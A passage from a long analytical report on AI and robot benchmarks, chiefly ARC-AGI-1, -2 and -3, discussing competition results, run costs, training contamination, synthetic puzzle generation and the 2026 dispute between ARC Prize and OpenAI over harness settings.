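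One of the new tasks came up at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Humanoids there struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026), though two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, as Randolph writes in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

The Beijing games also included a household contest, which Tao (2026) describes in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*. Thirty-eight teams sent robots into a real flat to tidy the living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry, for a single score out of 300. At an unscheduled moment, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume its task. If a person intervened, the score for the whole run was halved. Combining the chores in one score makes it less worthwhile to build a device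 for just one of them, as in DARPA's finals, and the interruption makes it risky to replay a fixed sequence of movements. Teams could still practise the chores. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026) reported that no robot could yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to the machine through to ironing the clothes.

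## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles meant to be impossible to prepare for

Robot companies could practise for Holson's contest because they knew which chores it included. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a set of puzzles that he hoped nobody could practise for. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. By December 2026, four teams had scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the organizers had kept hidden from them.

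Chollet made the puzzles because he thought that skill at a known task proves little when a builder can "buy" it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that stores situations and the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. This is a very weak kind of generalization, and more data doesn't strengthen it. But a video game can supply endless situations, so someone could fill the table until almost every new situation had a close match. The table would then play that game well but be useless for anything else.

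Chollet thought something like this had happened with OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. To compare two systems, a tester has to know how much knowledge the builders put in, how much data each system trained on, and how much the test tasks differ from both. He thus measures a narrow solution by the knowledge and data it requires, whereas the cost model measures it in dollars.

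### An easy puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, followed by one or more unpaired grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to each unpaired grid, and get every cell right. The test-taker gets two attempts.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) shows an easy example with nine-by-nine grids. Each input is black except for a few single coloured cells. The output adds a yellow cell at each corner of every red cell and an orange cell on each side of every blue cell. Cells of other colours stay as they were. Most people see the rule within seconds.

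There are 10^81 ways to colour a nine-by-nine grid with ten colours, so a table of every possible grid would be as impossible to store as Block's table of conversations. But an engineer who has seen this puzzle can write its rule in a few lines of code. A narrow solution takes almost no effort for any puzzle the builder can see, so the test has to keep the scored puzzles hidden from the builder.

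*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's defining feature as that nobody should be able to practise for a puzzle beforehand. Every puzzle follows its own rule, so a program that solves one doesn't help with the next, and three examples are far too few to train an ordinary neural network. Official scores come only from hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and 240 hidden ones. Half of the hidden puzzles are private, and the other half are "semi-private" because the organizers send them to commercial models over the internet and they could leak.

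People made the puzzles by hand, so nobody had a program for producing more of them. In 2019 several tests for game-playing systems used a program to produce new levels, and Chollet objected that developers could run the same program to get as much training data as they wanted.

The puzzles also assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, simple shapes and small-number arithmetic. This keeps the test fair to people and gives no advantage to a system that stores many facts. But it also gives someone building a narrow system a short list of concepts to cover. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. In the cost model, this is the case where tasks share structure and the builder can build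 one toolkit and reuse it.

People find the puzzles fairly easy, though not as easy as the designers' figures suggest. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

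Chollet warned that the puzzles might have weaknesses he hadn't foreseen, and he planned to use public competition to expose them. He didn't claim that the design ruled out shortcuts, and he called his hopes for ARC speculative, comparing them with the hopes people once had for chess.

### From program search to o3

The first competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. He wrote a library of operations on grids, such as cropping, mirroring and picking out objects, and a program that tried chains of these operations until one reproduced all the example pairs. A library of 100 operations gives 100 million chains of four, which a computer can search, and nearly all the wrong ones fail on the examples.

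Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the competitions, later concluded that such methods could solve a large share of ARC-AGI-1, and that solving those puzzles therefore gave little evidence about general intelligence. For roughly half the test, hiding the puzzles had not made a narrow solution hard to build, because the builder could prepare for the parts that rules are made of without foreseeing any particular rule.

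Progress was slow until 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The leading teams used test-time training, in which a model continues to learn during the test. Given a new puzzle, the software hides the output of one example pair, has the model predict it from the other pairs, and uses the correct output to adjust the model. It also rotates, reflects and recolours the grids to turn a few examples into many exercises. The adjusted model then attempts the real question. One team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% by using a model trained this way to generate several candidate answers, then keeping those that the model still rated as likely when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

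This was closer to what Chollet had asked for, since the system learned each new rule from a few examples. But the developers had trained it on large numbers of grid puzzles beforehand, and it would have needed similar preparation to learn any other kind of task this way.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles at about $20 each. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, at about $3,400 a puzzle if cost rose in proportion. OpenAI hadn't set a price yet, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. GPT-4o, an earlier general model without this kind of reasoning, had scored about 5%.

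OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The designers publish those puzzles for training, so this broke no rule, but it gave a general model some preparation for the format. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-2*.

### A harder set, at 20 cents or $31 a puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules. Its first competition, in 2025, had 1,455 teams. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia engineers, won with a score of 24% on the private puzzles, at a run cost of $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC improved on the ARChitects' method and trained a small model on 3.26 million samples made from synthetic puzzles and variations of existing ones.

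Commercial models did better, at a higher price. Chollet and colleagues verified that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 a puzzle, and that a harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54% at $31 a puzzle. A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's harness has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs it, checks the result, has the model fix any errors, and combines several independent runs. On 100 puzzles, the harness would solve 23 more for an extra $3,019, or about $131 for each additional puzzle solved.

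A reader objected that Poetiq's method was specific to ARC. Poetiq replied that its ARC solver was specialized but that the broader system behind it was for general use. Chollet and colleagues agree that the solver was specialized, since they describe all the harnesses they had seen by then as specific to one domain.

| Date | System | Hidden puzzles used | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Run cost per puzzle |
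|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC | Private | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's solver | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |

The last two rows come from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). Without a harness, GPT-5.2 Pro matched the score of Poetiq's harness at half the price. Harness prices also fell quickly. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports 87.8% at $3.98 a puzzle with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and lists Imbue's rival system at 95.1% for $8.71. Both results are for the public evaluation puzzles, which the models may have seen in training.

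Some researchers used very small networks instead. One has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 4 billion in the model NVARC later released. It drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and isn't trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and searches for the shortest description that accounts for the grids, which takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

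These networks are evidence against the version of the cost argument in which a narrow program must be longer than a general one, because they are tiny and handle only grids. They also pass part of Chollet's test. CompressARC in particular uses almost no data to solve puzzles that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. A system can evidently generalize well within one format and still be narrow.

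### The 2026 competition

The competition's target was 85% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams beat it and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen also took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). All the winning systems are open source and run offline.

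*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes what went into an entry that scored 87.22% on the semi-private puzzles that teams could use during the competition. Several agents, all running the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. To fit the model on the competition's computer, Frieder removed parts of it, stored the remaining numbers less precisely and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. The entry also used weights from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its successes. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

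Alibaba had paid to develop Qwen, the general part, and given it away, so Frieder paid only for the adaptation. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) used the same model under the same limits and reached 56.67%, so better adaptation added about 30 points. Not all of that adaptation was specific to ARC, since anyone who wants to run a large model on a small computer could reuse much of it.

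Nobody seems to have come close to 85% without a general model. The best result Faisal mentions for a network trained from scratch is 35.69%, on the semi-private puzzles. A score above 85% is therefore still good evidence that a system contains a general model, but such models are now free to download.

### Costs that the price per puzzle leaves out

The competition limits how much computation an entry can use while it runs. Each entry has twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, without internet access, to attempt 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that a mid-sized open model can write about 62,000 tokens per test grid in that time. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, used 138,000 tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens.

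Like other caps on run cost, this one gives teams a strong reason to do more of the work beforehand, when nobody counts the cost. NVARC's $0.20 a puzzle leaves out the cost of making 3.26 million training samples. Nguyen and Trinh spent 56 hours on 14 processors generating puzzles and another 26 hours checking them, then made 189 runs on the hidden set. At $0.20 a puzzle, those runs alone would cost about $9,000. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or the cost of the models they started with.

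ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per puzzle and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. In Chollet's definition, though, efficiency depends on how much knowledge and data a system needs to acquire a skill, and the chart shows neither. A lookup table filled at enormous expense would have the best position on the chart, because it would score high and cost almost nothing to run.

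AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks, shows how cheap a narrow system can look. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that it solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries of 2025. That price covers 30 seconds on an ordinary processor but not the work of designing the pattern-matchers that guide the search, which supplied most of the program's knowledge.

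The cost figure is more complete for systems that start with no prior training. Vakde trained a small network from scratch during the test, in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The 67 cents in Vakde's title covers all the network's training and leaves out only Vakde's own labour. If a narrow network can score 44% for less than a dollar, a score of that size on ARC-AGI-1 is very little evidence of generality.

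### Puzzles written by models

Chollet's design depended on new puzzles being scarce, which they were as long as people had to invent each one. Language models ended that scarcity. Researchers had already written programs that generate endless new examples of the public puzzles' rules. A later project, BARC, started with a few such programs and had a language model write more, with new rules.

Once a computer can make puzzles, a developer can set up a loop:

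1. A model writes a program that generates a puzzle, so the correct answer is known from the start.
2. A model tries to solve the puzzle and writes out its reasoning.
3. Software compares the answer with the correct one, cell by cell, and discards the failures.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and the improved model attempts more puzzles.

The check in the third step is unusual because it takes almost no compute and never makes a mistake. Chollet and colleagues write that AI can now reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the necessary knowledge and the answers can be verified. ARC has had exact answers from the beginning, and synthetic puzzles can supply the knowledge.

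Published prices give a rough idea of what it would cost to generate correct solutions to synthetic puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.45 a puzzle. If the synthetic puzzles were about as hard, 100,000 attempts would cost $45,000 and yield about 42,000 correct solutions, at just over a dollar each. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford the total.

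The loop could again let a system pass with something close to a lookup table. Chollet distinguished local generalization, where a system handles new cases of a kind it has sampled densely, from broad generalization, where it handles situations its makers couldn't foresee. Each hidden puzzle is new to a system trained on millions of synthetic ones, so a correct answer still counts as generalization. But if the synthetic puzzles cover most combinations of a few childhood concepts, the hidden puzzle has many close neighbours, and local generalization may be enough to solve it. Hiding the 240 puzzles can't prevent this, because the developer trains the system on the whole family of puzzles they belong to.

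It is less clear how much synthetic practice has contributed. NVARC and the top teams of 2024 relied on it. SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts to write solutions, improved open models' results on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%. But when Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, training on them produced no improvement over a model they had trained on 1,920 real puzzle records.

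That negative result is weaker than it sounds. The experiment started from NVARC's released model, which had already trained on a huge number of synthetic puzzles, so another 96,000 may have added little. The new puzzles also looked different from ARC's. The output grid was the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and the typical synthetic grid was about twice as large. No language model helped write the rules. The experiment shows that more puzzles don't automatically help, but leaves open whether puzzles closer to ARC's would.

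Nguyen and Trinh also tried the later steps of the loop. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own solutions that had reached the right answer. This training and a better procedure for running the model raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, but most of the gain came from the procedure.

### Colours that nobody mentioned

Companies that sell frontier models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't see whether they have used such a loop. They had a motive to use one, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025.

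The best-known clue to contamination comes from Gemini 3. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits from 0 to 9, and only people see them in colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data, and describe it as a new form of contamination.

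The model's use of the code is good evidence that its training data included ARC material, because nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta. But that material could have come from ordinary web pages, since the public puzzles, their solutions and many discussions of them have been online since 2019. The code doesn't show that Google deliberately trained on ARC puzzles, made synthetic ones or had seen any of the hidden ones. ARC Prize believed familiarity with ARC was helping models, but couldn't say by how much.

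Land's results make it less likely that the solver did well because its underlying models remembered the answers to public puzzles. If they had, its score should have dropped sharply on hidden ones. It fell only from 76.1% to 72.9%, and Land attributes part of the drop to technical problems with OpenAI's service. The small gap is consistent with a system that solves new puzzles in a familiar format, but it doesn't show whether a model is good at finding rules in general or has practised on puzzles of this kind.

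### What the scores showed

The Decoder concluded in 2026 that both sets of puzzles were saturated, but that saturating them had taken real breakthroughs. The best support for the claim about breakthroughs is the jump from GPT-4o's 5% to the o3 preview's 75.7%. Earlier models had failed for years while they improved at almost everything else. The new score reflected a change that soon brought results in other fields, which a narrow grid solver would not have achieved. Chollet and colleagues point out that reasoning systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a major programming contest in 2025.

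A high ARC score from a commercial model is stronger evidence of general ability when the model has also improved on unrelated tasks. NVARC's 24% can't be checked this way because its model only outputs grids. The ARC score alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of entrant, although it was supposed to.

A correct grid may also be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *PotARCin* (2026) asked models to define a puzzle's rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and work backwards from output to input. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid for 84.2% of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles but passed all five extra checks on only 46.6%. Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes at once. The model passed each check separately 74% to 85% of the time, and if the results were independent, it would have passed all five on only 34%. It had some grasp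 of the rules, but that grasp was patchy.

The puzzles failed by the standard Chollet set in 2019. He wanted a test on which nobody could gain skill by adding knowledge or data, and developers found ways to gain a good deal of it. They needed about five years and a new kind of model to do so at scale. Until then, the cost argument held reasonably well for the harder half of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues now say that improving accuracy on this format is mostly an engineering problem, while improving efficiency still needs new scientific ideas.

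The 2026 competition was the last official one to use ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize had announced in March. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the example pairs with small games that come without instructions.

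## ARC-AGI-3: scoring efficiency and the dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by experimenting. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has learned.

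The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures, and people can finish most of them in a few minutes. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they encountered it. When the benchmark launched, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Faisal reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one test setup and 70.3% in another. Between the launch and November, ARC Prize and OpenAI argued about how much the software around a model should be allowed to help it.

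### Hidden games that differ in kind

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. As with ARC-AGI-2, half of the hidden games are semi-private and half are fully private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also gave the hidden games a wider range of rules than the public ones and kept the overlap between the two sets small. A developer who trains on a million variations of the public games should therefore still meet something unfamiliar in the test. In ARC-AGI-2, the public and hidden puzzles were so similar that a developer could cover most of the hidden set by training on synthetic puzzles.

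It is unclear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. According to the paper, the hidden games are significantly harder for both people and AI, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper's claim. ARC Prize checks the gap between public and hidden scores for signs that developers have tuned a system to the test, but the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which games are harder.

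ARC Prize also checked that the games differ from one another. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solvers combined. Suppose each game has a 400-line solver. If a single 400-line program solves both, the second game requires no extra code and the pair fails the check. If the shared program needs 500 lines, the pair passes. This is a cost argument that measures cost by program length.

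The check is easy to pass. Any program that solves both games also solves each one, so if the shortest solver for each game is 400 lines, a shared program needs at least 400. The check then catches the pair only if solving the second game takes no extra lines. If the shortest solvers are 600 and 200 lines, the check can't catch the pair even when the 600-line program solves both games, because the limit is 400. Real solvers are usually longer than necessary, so in practice the check may catch somewhat more pairs.

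Games that pass in pairs can still share a lot of code as a group. Suppose each 400-line solver consists of a 300-line toolkit for reading the grid and planning moves, plus 100 lines for the rules of that game. Any two games then need 500 lines and pass. But all 110 hidden games together need only 11,300 lines, about a quarter of the 44,000 that separate solvers would take. A builder can write the toolkit in advance, though not the 100 lines specific to a game they haven't seen.

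Making new games is expensive for the test maker. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people, who received $115 to $140 a session and $5 for each game they solved. If each person attended one session, the session fees alone came to about $56,000 to $68,000. The released test contains 135 games, about a third as many as the candidates.

### A score that counts only actions

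The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person took. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because early levels are easy and a player may get through them by luck. The overall score is the average across games.

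For example, a game might have five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and an AI might complete them in 10, 10, 20, 20 and 50 actions.

| Level | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 4.95 and the weights to 15, so the AI scores 33% although it finished the game. It would score 50% if the ratio weren't squared. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a player who needs twice as many actions as a person should get less than half the credit.

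To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This hardly affects the score, since a level completed at that limit earns only 4%.

Two caps limit the credit for unusually fast play. If a person needs 20 actions to finish a level and an AI needs only two, the uncapped ratio would be 10 and could outweigh the rest of the game. The paper therefore caps each level's score at 115%, although its printed formula squares that limit and gives about 132%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that quickly completes the first four of five levels but fails the last gets at most 10/15, or 67%.

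The human baseline represents a fairly good player. For each level, ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed it and uses someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48%, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

The scoring penalizes blind search. In a 2025 preview competition, the top two entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. The winner, from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. An entrant that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 now scores 1% for the level, if ARC Prize doesn't cut the attempt off first.

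But the paper counts only actions that affect the game, not thinking, computing or development. A system that simulates ten thousand possible actions and then takes one has used one action. ARC Prize publishes the price of each run, as it does for ARC-AGI-2, but the price doesn't change the score. A builder who wants a high score therefore has good reason to replace actions with computing and to do as much work as possible before the test.

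### The original rule against harnesses

ARC Prize expected builders to do much of that work in the harness around the model. Its paper distinguishes two ways of tailoring a system too closely to the test.

Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular games and then taking the test on them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human play, much as the OSWorld script replayed clicks. Hiring people to play all 25 public games for such recordings would cost roughly $500 at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers, who got through about nine games a session. ARC Prize therefore never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard.

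Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of similar synthetic games, or build a harness that includes advice on how to play them. This can also help on hidden games, so hiding them isn't enough to prevent it. ARC Prize objects that the resulting score partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the system, and that the gains don't carry over to any other field.

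ARC Prize responded in April by using no harness for official scores. It told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, and it supplied no tools. The paper compares this to a person walking into the testing centre without having heard of the games. It calls the aim developer-aware generalization, in Chollet's sense.

The paper supports the rule with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

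The 97.1% score with the harness shows that the model could read the grids and send its moves properly, so its failures without a harness had some other cause. The paper also concludes that harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. This is harder to accept, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers were working with, and the paper reports that the harness carried over to it extremely well. The harness didn't carry over to BP35 at all, but two games are too few to show which result is typical.

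The rule also covers only preparation that ARC Prize can see. A company could train its model on synthetic games and submit it without a harness, and the result would look like ability gained without special training. ARC Prize's testing policy provides a partial safeguard by requiring commercial providers on the official leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that this creates "sufficient commercial generalization pressure against benchmark overfitting", meaning that a company with that many customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles.

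This argument is reasonable against a purely narrow model, but much weaker against a general model with some narrow training on top, which is the more likely case. A company with that revenue can easily pay for the extra training, and its customers may never notice it.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the official test software for the low score.

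ARC Prize's software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol's input on the next turn included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most about the last 42 grids.

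OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction summarizes a long conversation instead of deleting its start. With these changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, and argues that a test should run a model the way customers do.

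Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to every customer and did not develop for the test. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each provider uses different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

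This rule depends on why somebody built a feature. In the cost model, a feature that a company already paid to build for other customers adds nothing to the cost of passing, and its usefulness elsewhere is a sign of generality. The rule is hard to apply because a feature built for a test can later become part of a general product. The April paper predicts that the best ideas from harness research will end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. A memory system that someone designs for these games in 2026 could be standard for every customer in 2027.

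The Decoder's headline comparison appears to mix scores from different sets of games. It put Sol's 38.3% ahead of the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. OpenAI's figure was for the public games, but Opus 5's appears to be for the hidden ones. The Decoder describes Opus 5's score as quadrupling the record, and the record on the hidden games was 7.8%. But there was some doubt about whether the official comparison had been fair to OpenAI, because ARC Prize may have been using an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

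### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published both results. ARC Prize's policy now defines two setups, each with its own label on the leaderboard.

The standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. The model receives the state of the game and replies with an action, in plain text or a simple structured format. It can write notes and choose which to carry forward through the game, but the harness does not carry forward its private reasoning.

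The provider adapter uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form testers can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long. Neither setup includes advice about the games, and by default ARC Prize doesn't give models extra tools in either, so they can't run code or search the web.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the score and price at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

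| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Price, standard harness | Price, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. In comparisons at the same level, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium.

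Astra's runs cost less with more thinking, because it finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests and used less text overall. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more. Enforcing the limit would have ruled out both of the famous scores, which illustrates how a cap on run cost can exclude a general system.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) notes that, in another run, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points more than the same model scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. With reasoning turned off, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a usable history of the game. Constantin also notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9%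 with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness.

Constantin's headline overstates the case, though. Astra needed a working memory to score 99.9%, but Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI ran it in July with the same two features, including a similar memory. Sol played public games and Astra played hidden ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to come from the adapter.

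OpenAI's case is strongest where ARC Prize compares models to people. A person in the testing centre can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but a model in the standard harness can't. Nothing in the adapter is specific to games, and OpenAI developed its features for customers who use the model for long tasks such as programming. A pass with the adapter is therefore fair evidence about the system that customers buy.

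The case for the standard harness is that it gives every company's model the same conditions. It also keeps the model's memory in plain-text notes that anyone can read, whereas outsiders can't read the reasoning the adapter stores. And the leading models still get different scores with the standard harness, while their scores barely differ with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
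|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the 79% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, while Faisal, the source of the other scores in the table, gives 81.2%. Either figure puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. Fable 5.2's score shows that a model can do well with only its own notes. Knowing what to write down is a useful skill, and a test that requires it isn't unfair just because some models are bad at it. But the standard score then combines two abilities, working out an unfamiliar game and keeping good notes in a particular interface. A low standard score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn new games, as the last two rows of the table show.

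The adapter scores are good evidence that these systems can learn unfamiliar games of this type about as efficiently as a capable person. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out the rules of a game, wrote them as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state. But no setup shows whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Either broad improvement or targeted training could have produced that jump. ARC Prize's team points to broad improvement. According to Faisal, they see the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore in the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude.

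A general system still costs more to run on these games than human testers do. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 to $21 a game, including the $5 bonus for solving it.

### Open models on one graphics card

The 2026 competition allowed harnesses of any kind but limited the computing resources they could use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible entrant to reach 100%, but nobody reached that score. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

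Tufa Labs had switched to a language model since the preview, when it used a small network that learned which actions had an effect. ARC Prize describes The Duck, the lab's entry for an interim prize in June, as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

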